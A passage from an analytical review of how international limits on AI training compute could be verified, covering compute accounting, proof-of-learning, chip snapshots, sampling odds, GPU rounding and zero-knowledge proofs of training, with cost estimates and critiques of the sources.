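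Developers can evade a compute limit that applies to each data centre by splitting a training run across several. Under a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP per data centre, four data centres could each contribute 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to one model and truthfully report a figure below the limit, although the total is 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Scher and Thiergart think covert developers might combine groups of about 5,000 chips in this way. The limit should therefore apply to the total compute used to train a model, and the sites should use a shared commitment to the model's weights so that the verifier can recognise the parts of one run.

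Because an existing model can be trained further, or fine-tuned, the treaty must specify the starting count, *F*<sub>0</sub>. If the count restarts at zero, a laboratory can stay under the limit by dividing a long run into short ones. If it includes all earlier training, nobody could fine-tune a model that was already over the limit when the treaty began. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Their separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for later training is a sensible compromise, but it applies to each run. Ten successive runs of 9 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would add almost 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to the same model, so the treaty would also need a rule for adding up runs that build on one another.

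### Three claims and the evidence for them

Even with an agreed way of counting compute, "this run stayed below *X*" is a much narrower claim than "this data centre did no frontier training" or "all our compute is accounted for".

The claim about a single run suits a zero-knowledge proof best. The prover needs a commitment to the data, the model's design and the starting weights, a record of the training steps, and physical evidence that real machines performed them. But the proof covers only that run, so a laboratory could prove that a small model stayed within the limit while training a large one that exceeded it.

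The claim about a data centre requires evidence about the machines, but may not require any about the models. For a very small site, counting the chips is enough. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit numbers at half their top speed, would take about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. This is one reason their draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s from monitoring. On the same assumptions, 10,000 H100s would reach that total in 28 hours, so verifying a large site requires evidence that the chips could not have worked together on training.

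Scher and Thiergart consider limits on data connections especially promising. A group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another and a slow link to everything else. The slow link would carry enough text to serve customers but not the corrections that chips exchange during a large training run. Inspectors would have to physically check that the chips are separated this way. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, which would erase new versions of a model before anyone could copy them out in full. The essay's guess is that developers would need at least a year to devise training methods that get around such measures, unless AI sped up their research.

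A company that claims to account for all its compute needs a complete list of its chips and a record of what each one did. Dean and Larsen want companies to log every workload with its chip-hours, user, time and data, sort the workloads into categories and publish each category's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks, after an outside audit. In their example, research that makes AI more capable takes 66% of compute without a slowdown and 20% with one. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every restriction on the inputs to AI research depends on accounts like these, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. A proof could establish that the entries add up, but proving that each entry is in the right category would be much harder, because Dean and Larsen have no crisp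 definition of research that increases capabilities, as they admit.

How complete the accounts must be depends on the limit. The site with 10,000 chips could perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 28 hours, about 0.3% of a year, so the verifier could rule out a run of that size only if the records accounted for more than 99.7% of the site's capacity. For a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the verifier could tolerate gaps of up to 32%. Dean and Larsen believe that extra safeguards could keep the error in their accounts to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That may be accurate enough to check whether a company has cut its research from 66% to 20%. But if 6% of the 10,000 chips' time were missing from the records, the gap could hide about 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP a year, nearly 19 times the treaty draft's cap.

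### Is a total informative enough?

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, doubts that verifying a model's total training FLOP, or how compute is split between training and use, would be enough to stop covert development. He imagines an agreement under which states keep their models' reasoning readable, register models during training, deploy only approved ones and ban certain uses. A FLOP total reveals almost nothing about compliance with any of these rules, so he wants evidence that can identify each pass of data through a model.

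This objection to compute limits is only partly convincing. None of Cankaya's example rules is a compute limit, and for a rule about FLOP, the verifier needs the total. But he is right that a total for one declared model gives no assurance about undeclared work. A fixed limit also allows more capable models as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could produce what once took 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict these before training. They also propose restrictions on research to slow the improvement in methods.

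A coarse number's main advantage is that rivals may be able to agree on it. Scher and colleagues compare their cap to the 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and argue that numbers prevent disputes over what words mean. A 2025 United Nations brief, *verification of frontier ai*, lists the amount and allocation of compute among what inspectors could verify now or soon. Finer evidence is also more likely to expose secrets. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States asked for seven. They disagreed partly because inspections were also opportunities for espionage. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify from a distance.

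The two positions are easier to reconcile if the parties separate what they record from what they reveal. In Cankaya's own design, the detailed evidence stays inside the data centre, the verifier receives only hashes of it, and a secure facility checks random samples and releases an answer in an agreed format. That answer could be as coarse as "within the limit", with the detailed record kept in case the verifier has reason to doubt the answer.

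## Recording a training run and rechecking random samples

A detailed record of a training run can support a coarse answer about it only if the prover can't rewrite the record afterwards and can't predict which parts the verifier will check. In most proposals for verifying training, the prover commits to the data, the starting weights and the intermediate results while it trains. The verifier later picks points at random, and the prover has to reproduce what it committed to at each one. Repeating the whole run would be more thorough, but Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government would then need as much computing power for audits as all the developers use for training.

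### Commit first, challenge later

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe the order of events most carefully. Before training, the prover publishes a hash that commits it to the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights. The verifier chooses a secret random number, the audit seed, and publishes a commitment to it. During training, the prover publishes Merkle roots of the new weights and of selected intermediate results. It uses a hash to link each entry to the previous one, so it can't change an old entry without changing all the later ones. When the run ends, the verifier signs the last link and only then reveals the seed. A public formula turns the seed into a list of steps, layers and individual numbers that the prover must open.

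If the prover knew the seed during training, it could train honestly at the sampled points and cheat everywhere else. The verifier's commitment to the seed also protects the prover, because the verifier can't study the finished record and then request the parts that interest it most. A prover that can't open a sampled point fails the check. Otherwise, it could withhold data that would expose cheating and get a new sample.

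The prover therefore has to keep everything it might need to open. One copy of the weights of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, so saving a copy at every step would take 81 terabytes for 100 steps and 81 petabytes for 100,000. The prover could instead save occasional copies and replay the training from the nearest one, but this works only if the replay gives the same numbers, which GPUs don't do by default. It could also divide the run into windows, each with its own seed, and delete each window's data after the check.

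### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a record of this kind designed for other purposes. It is meant to let the owner of a stolen model prove who trained it, and to let a company that hires untrusted machines check that they did the work. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and logs which data went into each step, a hash of those data, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. The trainer then encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it.

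The verifier first checks the starting weights. If the trainer claims they were random, a statistical test compares them with the distribution they supposedly came from. If the trainer started from an existing model, it must supply a proof for that model too. Under a compute limit, this chain of proofs could also establish how much compute went into the starting model. The verifier then loads one of the saved copies, repeats the logged steps up to the next copy, and compares the result with what the trainer saved. In each pass through the data, it rechecks the segments with the largest changes in the weights rather than a random sample, because honest training usually moves the weights in small steps and a forged log is more likely to contain a jump.

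Jia and colleagues wanted forging a proof to take at least as much computation as training the model. That is enough to settle a dispute over ownership, since a thief gains little if the forgery takes as much computation as training. But a government that wants to hide a forbidden model might be willing to do that much computation twice, once to train the model and once to forge a proof. Researchers later found that proof-of-learning could be deceived and have since proposed further checks.

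### Shavit's scheme for compute rules

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) makes this idea the basis of the first full scheme for verifying compliance with rules on training compute. It assumes that the prover wants to break the rule but will do so only if it expects to appear compliant. Such a prover could leave a training run out of its records, so the scheme starts with the chips.

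In a large training run, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory. The chip's firmware (its built-in software) pauses the chip at random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, and copies that part to storage. It also stores a hash of the copy where the owner can't alter it. The timing has to be random, or the owner could load innocuous weights just before each snapshot. Each snapshot contains millions or billions of numbers that depend on almost every detail of the training, so it should be very hard to invent a different run that would have produced the same snapshot.

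For each snapshot, the owner must supply hashes of a training transcript, made up of the settings, the data in order and the weights saved along the way. The two sides then rerun selected segments and check that the training leads to weights that match the snapshot. Once they accept the transcript, they can work out how much compute the run used. Small runs need transcripts too, because nobody can tell from a snapshot alone whether it came from a small or large run.

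The last part is physical inspection. Shavit expects that an owner with unlimited access to a chip could defeat its firmware, but probably not without damaging the chip in a way that inspectors would notice. Inspectors therefore examine a random selection of chips. They compare the serial numbers with a registry of chip owners, read the logs and look for signs of tampering. An owner who doesn't want inspectors in the data centre can send the servers to a neutral site after removing their storage.

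Suppose the limit is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and an owner of 100,000 H100s secretly trains a model with twice that. Only snapshots from the second half of the run prove a violation, because the run is within the limit until then. If the second half takes a year, it occupies just over 300 chips running at full speed. Each of them has about a 95% chance of logging a snapshot within 30 days, so a chip picked at random has about a 0.3% chance of containing evidence. Shavit calculates that 771 inspections a year would give the verifier a 90% chance of finding evidence. Under the same assumptions, a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would require about 7,600 inspections a year, or nearly 8% of the chips.

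For a worldwide stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that enforcing the higher limit would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. Enforcing the lower limit would take roughly ten times as many inspectors as the higher one, so the scheme is much better suited to catching the largest runs than to enforcing a strict cap.

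The scheme also has gaps that more inspectors wouldn't close. AI training chips can also be used for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way for firmware to recognise training. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee wouldn't cover them. Many chips already sold also lack the necessary security features.

### Making a false transcript hard to write

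Shavit leaves open how to prove that a transcript describes the original run, but he suggests some rules that would help. If every run must start from weights that a known formula generates from a short seed, an owner can't report one long run as several short ones, each starting from the previous one's final weights. If the owner must commit to the settings and the order of the data before training, it can't choose them afterwards to fit a snapshot. Committing to the data order in advance is harder in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data during training.

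He also suggests that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a cheater can't prepare for them. But a prover that fears espionage will want to review any code that runs on its data, which conflicts with keeping the tests secret.

Choi and colleagues looked for a test that takes less computation to check whether the prover really trained on the data it declared. Their test relies on a model briefly doing better on text it has just seen. The verifier measures the model's prediction error on a segment of the data before and after the model supposedly trained on it, and compares the drop in error with the drop on unseen text. In experiments with GPT-2 and the Pythia family of language models, the largest drop usually came just after the model had trained on the segment. The pattern was clearer in a Pythia model with a billion parameters than in one with 70 million.

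The verifier can use the same measurement to estimate how much of the declared data the prover skipped. The verifier first finds the score that 10% of the unseen texts fall below. If the prover had skipped the whole segment, about 10% of the segment's texts should also fall below that score. If only 2% do, the prover skipped at most about a fifth of the segment's texts.

These checks can take as little as 1.3% of the original run's compute, and the verifier can apply the memory test to every segment. But Choi and colleagues don't claim that the checks are provably secure, and they accept that any efficient check will almost certainly miss changes to a few data points. The memory test is designed to detect data that the prover declared but did not use, whereas a prover under a compute limit has more reason to hide data that it used. Rerunning a segment is better at detecting hidden data, because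 training on the declared data alone should not produce the next saved weights.

### How much a random sample catches

Suppose that a fraction *f* of the entries in a record is false. An entry picked at random is genuine with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance that *k* independent picks all miss the false ones is

(1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If 1% of the entries are false and the verifier checks 4,605 entries at random, the chance of missing every false one is 0.99<sup>4,605</sup>, or about 10<sup>−20</sup>. A verifier satisfied with a 99% chance of detection needs only 459 checks. When the fraction of false entries, *f*, is small, the number of checks needed is roughly ln(1/*m*)/*f*, where *m* is the acceptable chance of a miss. For the same *f*, a table with a billion entries takes no more checks than one with a million, but halving *f* doubles the number of checks.

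Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use the sample size of 4,605 for checking the numbers within a single large calculation. For whole training steps, they consider a sample of 1,000. If 1% of the steps are false, the chance of missing them all is about 4 in 100,000. But if only one of 100,000 steps is false, the verifier has a 1% chance of catching it and would have to check 99,000 steps to raise that to 99%.

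A prover usually has to falsify more than one training step to exceed a compute limit. If it trains on twice as much data as it declared, half of its steps use undeclared data, and seven random checks of the inputs have a 99% chance of finding at least one. If it trains on only 10% more than it declared, 49 checks give the same chance. A rule against training on particular data is harder to enforce with random checks, because a single batch could break it.

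A prover could also exceed a compute limit with a single false step, by training a copy of the model in secret and then replacing the weights in the official run with the result. Every other step would be genuine, so a random sample of 1,000 steps out of 100,000 would miss the replacement 99% of the time. However, the replacement would probably be an unusually large change in the weights, and Jia and colleagues check the largest changes first. If the prover spread the change over 1,000 steps to make it less conspicuous, 1% of the steps would be false and the random sample would almost certainly find one. A verifier should therefore check the largest changes as well as random steps. It can't determine the size of the changes from hashes, but Shavit suggests that the prover disclose the distance between successive saved weights.

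Neither method can find a step that the prover never recorded. A network tap could reveal one, because the chips would exchange more messages than the record accounts for.

### Why GPUs don't give the same answer twice

Rechecking assumes that an honest prover can reproduce its own results. This is difficult on GPUs, because computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and the order in which it combines the partial results can vary from run to run. The differences are tiny at first, but each training step builds on the last, so two runs of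 the same training diverge.

Even the smallest difference changes the hash, so a verifier who wants to allow for rounding has to compare the weights themselves.

Jia and colleagues accept a rerun if the weights end up within a set distance of the saved ones. The right distance depends on the hardware, the model, the data and the number of steps between saved copies, and they suggest that the law could set an acceptable range. Choi and colleagues measure this distance relative to how far the weights moved between saved copies, so that the same threshold can apply to fast and slow phases of training. With either method, a strict threshold will sometimes fail an honest prover, but loosening it gives a dishonest prover some room to cheat.

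The alternative is to make the GPUs add in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured how much this slowed the training of a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s. Each step took 1.6% longer with text sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% longer with 4,096 tokens, and 8.2% longer with 8,192 tokens. Most of the delay came from attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others, while the GPUs were calculating corrections to the weights. On a $100 million training run, these delays would add between $1.6 million and $8.2 million.

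The overhead might be higher for a frontier run, because training on thousands of chips requires techniques that training on eight doesn't. Developers split individual layers of very large models across the chips in a server, which then have to add up large arrays between them. The settings that fix the order of these additions reduced the speed of transfers between chips by at least 64%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this could lengthen each training step by 6–10%, although the chips may be able to do other work during the transfers. They propose writing special software for these additions. Nobody has measured the total overhead at frontier scale.

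Newer research might speed up exactly repeatable training or make exact repetition unnecessary. DASH, a method Qiang and colleagues presented in 2026, reschedules the attention calculation so that it keeps a fixed order but runs up to 1.28 times as fast as the usual fixed-order version. Bitan, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a proof technique in 2025 that tolerates a limited amount of error in a calculation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the technique promising, but nobody has yet found a tight enough bound to separate rounding errors from deliberate changes in training.

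### Who sees the data

The hashes keep the record secret only until the verifier challenges it. To rerun a segment, somebody needs the actual data and weights.

In proof-of-learning, the verifier reruns the sampled steps, so it must see the data used in them. The trainer can limit what it hands over by holding back private data until the verifier asks for them. If the verifier rechecks 1% of the steps in a single pass through the dataset, it sees 1% of the data. If the trainer makes ten passes and shuffles the data each time, the verifier sees nearly 10%. But the log also contains the saved weights, so the verifier receives the model too. Choi and colleagues likewise assume a verifier that both sides trust with everything, and leave confidentiality to later work. A national regulator might be acceptable in this role, but a rival state would not be.

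Shavit's solution is a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both sides trust. It has no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. The verifier supplies the hashes it has collected, and the prover brings the data, settings and weights. The cluster confirms that these match the hashes, reruns the chosen segments and reports only whether the prover passed. The verifier never sees the data if the cluster works as both sides believe, so privacy depends on the security of the room and the machines in it. The hashes only ensure that the prover brings the right files.

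Such a cluster would have to be large. Rechecking 1% of Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B would take 1,000 H100s about 11 days at 40% of full speed. Different kinds of chips round numbers differently, and Shavit suggests each kind may need its own cluster. Two rival states would have to build and guard these data centres together, or find a way for the prover to recompute the samples on its own machines and prove the result in zero knowledge.

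## Proving the record in zero knowledge

Rival states could do without a shared trusted cluster if the prover rechecked the sampled steps on its own machines and proved the results in zero knowledge. Cryptographers have been building systems for proving claims about neural networks for several years, mostly for companies that want to reassure their customers. None of these systems can handle a frontier training run, but a design from June 2026 might make it practical to prove selected parts of one.

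### Earlier proofs for neural networks

The first large systems proved inference, the use of a finished model. The prover commits to the weights and shows that they produce a particular output from a particular input. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that ZKML, a 2024 compiler that turns models into arithmetic circuits, took about an hour to produce a proof for a version of GPT-2 with 81 million parameters. zkLLM, from the same year, handled models with up to 13 billion parameters. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, it needed 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of a 2,048-token text through the largest of these. At that rate, the same GPU would take about 194,000 years to prove one pass over the 15.6 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. This estimate covers only inference, not training, and assumes a model one-thirtieth the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

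Training is harder to prove because each step depends on the previous one and includes a forward pass through the model, a backward pass that works out the corrections to the weights, and an update that applies them. Haochen Sun and Hongyang Zhang describe their system *zkDL* (2023) as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training. Balan and colleagues note that it took less than a second per update for a network with eight layers and 10 million parameters.

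In the same year, Garg, Goel and colleagues published *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*. They wrote that such a proof should establish that a committed model resulted from running a declared algorithm on a committed dataset. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes their early measurements of which parts of training take the most work to prove. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Garg and Goel protocol worked only for very simple models, such as logistic regression. Kaizen, a 2024 system, could prove the training of the image-recognition network VGG-11, but took about 15 minutes per step.

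VeriLoRA (2026) came closer to current language models by proving LoRA fine-tuning, a less compute-intensive kind of training that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. One step with a model of 13 billion parameters took about 250 seconds to prove, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, which shares an author with VeriLoRA, reports 327 seconds for a LoRA step with 2,048 tokens. Checking the proof took between 14% and 31% as long as making it, so verification can take far longer than a few milliseconds.

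### Rounding and the cost of proving everything

Proof systems calculate in a finite field, such as the whole numbers below a large prime, where totals wrap around as on a clock. Addition in a finite field is exact and gives the same total in any order, but a GPU rounds after each addition, so its total can depend on the order. In the earlier example, a computer added 100, 0.4 and 0.4 and got either 100 or 101. A proof system could multiply the numbers by ten and prove that 1,000, 4 and 4 add up to 1,008, but that corresponds to 100.8, which matches neither of the computer's answers.

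The earlier systems accept this mismatch. They convert the model to whole numbers and prove what the converted model does. This is tolerable for inference, because one answer from the converted model is usually close enough to the original's. In training, the differences accumulate, so the proof describes a different run from the one that took place.

Rounding also rules out a valuable shortcut. To check that a matrix *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, the verifier can pick a random vector *r* and test whether

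*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

If each matrix has *n* rows and *n* columns, the test takes about 3*n*<sup>2</sup> multiplications instead of *n*<sup>3</sup>. For *n* = 16,384, the width of Llama 3.1 405B, that is over 5,000 times fewer. In exact arithmetic, a wrong *C* almost always fails the test. But a GPU adds the numbers on each side in a different order and rounds them differently, so the test would also reject correct results.

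Without such shortcuts, proving every operation takes an enormous amount of computation. One multiplication in a large finite field takes several ordinary integer operations, and until recently provers did not use the GPU circuits designed for AI. The prover must also account for every intermediate value. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* puts the total GPU memory for proving a single LoRA step on a model with 7 billion parameters at about 2.9 terabytes. The job fits on one GPU only because the prover works through the layers one at a time.

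Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote an estimate by Baker and colleagues that puts the overhead at about 5 × 10<sup>5</sup> times the cost of training. For a $100 million training run, that would be $50 trillion. Baker and colleagues also warned that such proofs would not hide the model's architecture, which a laboratory may want to protect as much as its data.

### A public checker for a private specification

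*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* argues that these problems come from the way researchers have built proofs so far. Peigné-Lefebvre and his co-authors propose a system for verifying the pre-training of dense models, but they have not implemented most of it.

Before training, the prover writes a training specification, a machine-readable description of one complete training step. It lists the operations in every layer, the number formats, the order of additions, the messages between chips, and the rule for drawing each batch from the dataset. The prover keeps the specification private and publishes only the hash described earlier, which also covers the dataset and the starting weights.

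One public program, the proof checker, works for every model. It reads the specification as a secret input, confirms that the specification matches the published hash, and then checks the operations it describes. The verifier can read the checker's code without learning the model's design, but could still infer the number of layers from the length of the record and the rough size of the model from the amount of storage the prover needs.

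The checker runs inside a zkVM, which proves that it ran correctly. The training itself takes place outside, on ordinary GPUs. Suppose the verifier asks about one number in the output of a matrix multiplication in step 40,000:

1. The prover loads the stored weights, repeats the step on its own GPUs, and gives the checker the row of inputs, the column of weights and the output number. These values are called hints, and the checker does not trust them.
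2. The checker uses Merkle paths to confirm that the prover committed to exactly these values during training.
3. It multiplies the 16,384 pairs of inputs and weights, adds the products in the specified order, rounds as the GPU would, and confirms that the result matches the output number to the last bit.
4. If the number later travelled between servers, the checker confirms that it also appears in the message that a network device recorded.

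The verifier receives a proof that all these checks succeeded, but never sees the inputs, the weights or the output.

Supplying results as hints saves work when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, because the zkVM has to prove only the checking. For example, a program given 17 and 23 as the factors of 391 can confirm them with one multiplication. But rounding rules out such a shortcut for matrix multiplication, so the checker has to recalculate every number it examines. It saves work by examining only a small sample, by default 4,605 numbers from each large matrix.

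To handle rounding, the design adds special circuits to the zkVM. The multiplication circuit splits each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and leading digits, which are all whole numbers, and enforces the rules for multiplying, adding and rounding them. The proof system still uses exact arithmetic, but it proves a statement about the rounded numbers that the GPU produced. By the proposal's estimate, one multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints, the equations that the values in a proof must satisfy. If the zkVM imitated floating-point arithmetic in ordinary software, the same operation would take about 1,000 processor cycles, and the zkVM would have to prove each one. Functions of a single 16-bit number are easier because they have only 65,536 possible inputs, so the checker can look up the answer in a complete table.

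### From the genesis proof to the running counter

The published hash commits the prover to a specification but doesn't show that any machine followed it. The genesis proof provides the first evidence that one did. After the prover publishes the hash, the verifier picks random items from the committed dataset, so the prover can't prepare the training step in advance. The prover trains the starting model on these items for one complete step, then proves that the items belong to the dataset and that the step followed the specification. The resulting weights become the first entry in the record.

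Step proofs cover the rest of the run. The verifier picks a step, part of the calculation and a random set of numbers, and the checker examines them as described above. The record links the separate proofs because one layer's committed output must be the next layer's committed input, and the weights after each step must follow from the previous weights and the corrections. A prover that falsifies one step therefore has to create a mismatch somewhere in the record, but the verifier will detect it only by sampling the place where it occurs.

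The running counter applies these proofs to a compute limit. Before training, the prover declares a maximum number of FLOP. Each step proof then calculates

*F*(*t*) = *F*(*t* − 1) + *F*<sub>step</sub>

and checks that *F*(*t*) is no higher than the maximum. Here *F*(*t*) is the total after step *t*, and *F*<sub>step</sub> is the number of operations that the specification gives for that step. Suppose a run like that of Llama 3.1 405B spreads 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP evenly over 100,000 steps. With a declared maximum of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the counter would reach the limit after about 26,300 steps, and the prover could produce no valid proof for any later step. The calculation adds one addition and one comparison to a proof with trillions of constraints.

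The verifier challenges only a sample of the steps, so no unbroken chain of proofs covers the counter. This should matter little for a dense model, because if every step has the same number of operations, the total is that number multiplied by the number of steps. It would matter more if the number of operations varied between steps, as it does in reinforcement learning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention a proof for every step as a possible upgrade but don't consider it ready to use.

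A more serious gap is that the genesis proof shows that training began from the committed weights, but not where those weights came from. A laboratory could secretly train a model for months, commit to the result as its starting weights, and begin the counter at zero. Shavit's rule that starting weights must come from a known formula and a short seed would prevent this for new models. For existing models, the counter would have to start from a verified earlier total. The design leaves proof of the weights' origin to a later version.

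The counter also reveals more than it needs to. It is public in the current design, so the verifier learns the exact number of operations per step and for the whole run. A verifier who also knew the number of tokens per step could estimate the number of parameters. A zero-knowledge proof could keep the counter secret and show only that it is within the limit. This would better suit an agreement between states that don't want to disclose how large their models are.

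### Estimated and measured costs

The costs below are for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and a training budget of $100 million.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints in a full-step proof | 2.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> | Estimated |
| Time for that proof on 1,024 GPUs | About 7 hours | Estimated |
| Size of the finished proof | About 200 KB | Estimated |
| Repeatable arithmetic during training | 1.6–8.2% overhead | Measured on a model with 7 billion parameters and eight GPUs |
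| Hashing during training | 0.5–1.5% overhead | Estimated |
| Total overhead during training | About 2–10% | Partly measured |
| A broad set of challenges | About $326,000 | Estimated |
| Challenges for a compute claim alone | $15,000–25,000 | Estimated |

The training overhead figure has only one direct measurement behind it, taken on a model about one-sixtieth the size. The hashing figure assumes a better program than the existing routine, which adds 1.6% to 3.3%.

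A full-step proof would need an estimated 2.1 × 10<sup>11</sup> constraints for each of 126 layers, or about 2.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> in total. If each GPU can process a million constraints per second, 1,024 GPUs would take about seven hours and cost about $14,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. The layers can be proved in parallel, so 16,384 GPUs could finish in 25 minutes at the same cost. The prover then folds the separate proofs into a single file of about 200 KB.

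Both main assumptions could be wrong. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept that a multiplication and addition might take from 50 to 150 constraints, and that a million constraints per second may be optimistic for circuits that imitate floating-point arithmetic. If the operation took 150 constraints and the GPUs ran at half the assumed speed, the proof would take about 23 hours, which would still be acceptable for an occasional check.

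Most challenges would be much smaller than a full step. The broad set in the table contains 10,000 checks of single operations at about $12 each, 500 checks of a layer's forward or backward pass at about $60 each, 100 checks that follow six layers in a row, and ten complete steps. The whole set would cost $326,000, or about 0.33% of the training budget, and the ten complete steps account for $140,000 of that. The cost of the challenges is therefore unlikely to stop a laboratory or a state from using such a system. The slower training would cost six to thirty times as much as the challenges.

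### Catching an understated run

A prover that wants to exceed a compute limit has to understate the size of the model, the amount of data or the number of steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think this makes a compute claim easier to check than a claim that the whole procedure was followed honestly.

If the real model is wider than the specification says, its weight matrices have more entries and their Merkle tree has a different shape, so the first weight the verifier requests should fail the check. If the model has extra layers, the output of the declared last layer will not be what the model used to make its predictions, and that layer's corrections will not match either. The extra layers may also generate more network traffic than the specification allows.

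For hidden data, the verifier asks the prover to show that the inputs to randomly chosen steps belong to the committed dataset. Suppose the prover used *a* times as much data as it declared. Then only a fraction 1/*a* of the recorded steps used declared data, and the chance that *Q* random checks all happen to land on those steps is *a*<sup>−*Q*</sup>. The chance of detection is therefore

1 − *a*<sup>−*Q*</sup>.

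If a prover used twice the declared data, the seven checks mentioned earlier would catch it with probability 1 − 1/128, or just over 99%. If it used ten times the declared data, two checks would be enough for 99%. If it exceeded its declaration by only 1%, the verifier would need 463 checks to reach 99%, but a violation that small probably wouldn't matter much to anyone's security.

The formula works only if the extra steps appear in the record. Every recorded step also adds to the counter, whatever data it used, so a prover trying to get around a compute limit has a stronger motive to leave the extra steps out. Like simple rechecking, the proof can't detect omitted steps, so the network device has to catch them by counting the exchanges between servers. If its count indicates 200,000 steps and the record contains 100,000, comparing the two numbers reveals the violation without a zero-knowledge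 proof.

The counter adds up only what the prover declared. The sampled proofs are evidence that the declared steps happened as described, but the evidence that nothing else happened comes from a physical device, which must monitor every link between servers and can't detect traffic between the chips inside a server. The estimate of $15,000–25,000 for a compute claim assumes that this device works, and covers the genesis proof, about ten data checks and the comparison of step counts.

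### How much of the saving comes from sampling

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put their overhead about five orders of magnitude below the estimate by Baker and colleagues, but the two figures cover different amounts of checking. Baker and colleagues estimated the overhead of a proof that covers the whole training calculation. In the newer design, the verifier challenges a small fraction of the steps, and the checker examines a small fraction of the numbers in each of those steps.

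The paper puts the saving from sampling within a step at about 82,000 times, but its figure of 5.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> constraints for a step without sampling is about 210,000 times the total with sampling. A direct count, with three multiplications per parameter for each of the 2,048 tokens in the calculation, gives only about 2.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> constraints and a saving of about 8,600 times. On any of these figures, proving every number in every step would take far too much computation to be practical.

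Even with sampling, proving a step takes far more work than performing it. Training a 405-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens takes about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, or about 13 seconds on one H100 at 40% of full speed. The proof would occupy 1,024 GPUs for seven hours, about two million times as much GPU time. That ratio is higher than the one Baker and colleagues gave for proving everything. The total proving work for the run stays low only because the verifier requests so few complete steps, ten out of 100,000 in the broad set of challenges.

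The seven-hour figure may also be too low for a complete step. If 100,000 steps use 15.6 trillion tokens, each step uses about 156 million, or 76,000 times the number used in the calculation. The correction to each weight sums contributions from every token in the batch, so proving a complete step would take many more operations unless the verifier also sampled smaller slices of the batch. That sampling could limit the computation, but the prover could then hide a small change in a slice that isn't checked.

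Sampling weakens the guarantee too. Cryptographers often design proofs so that a false one succeeds with a probability of about 2<sup>−128</sup>, which is negligible in practice. Here, even if 1% of the steps are false, a sample of 1,000 has about a 4 in 100,000 chance of missing them all, as calculated earlier. The checks within a step are weakest for attention. The GPU never stores attention's intermediate results, so the checker has to recalculate each sampled output from much further back. The design therefore examines only 500 attention outputs instead of 4,605. If 1% of them were false, the checker would miss them all about 0.7% of the time.

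These odds are probably good enough for a compute limit. A state that expects a 99% chance of being caught has little reason to cheat, and exceeding a limit by a wide margin usually leaves many false entries to find. Still, the title overstates what the paper shows. The special circuits are a plausible solution to the rounding problem, but sampling only avoids the need for a complete proof and doesn't reduce the computation one would take.

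### What nobody has built yet

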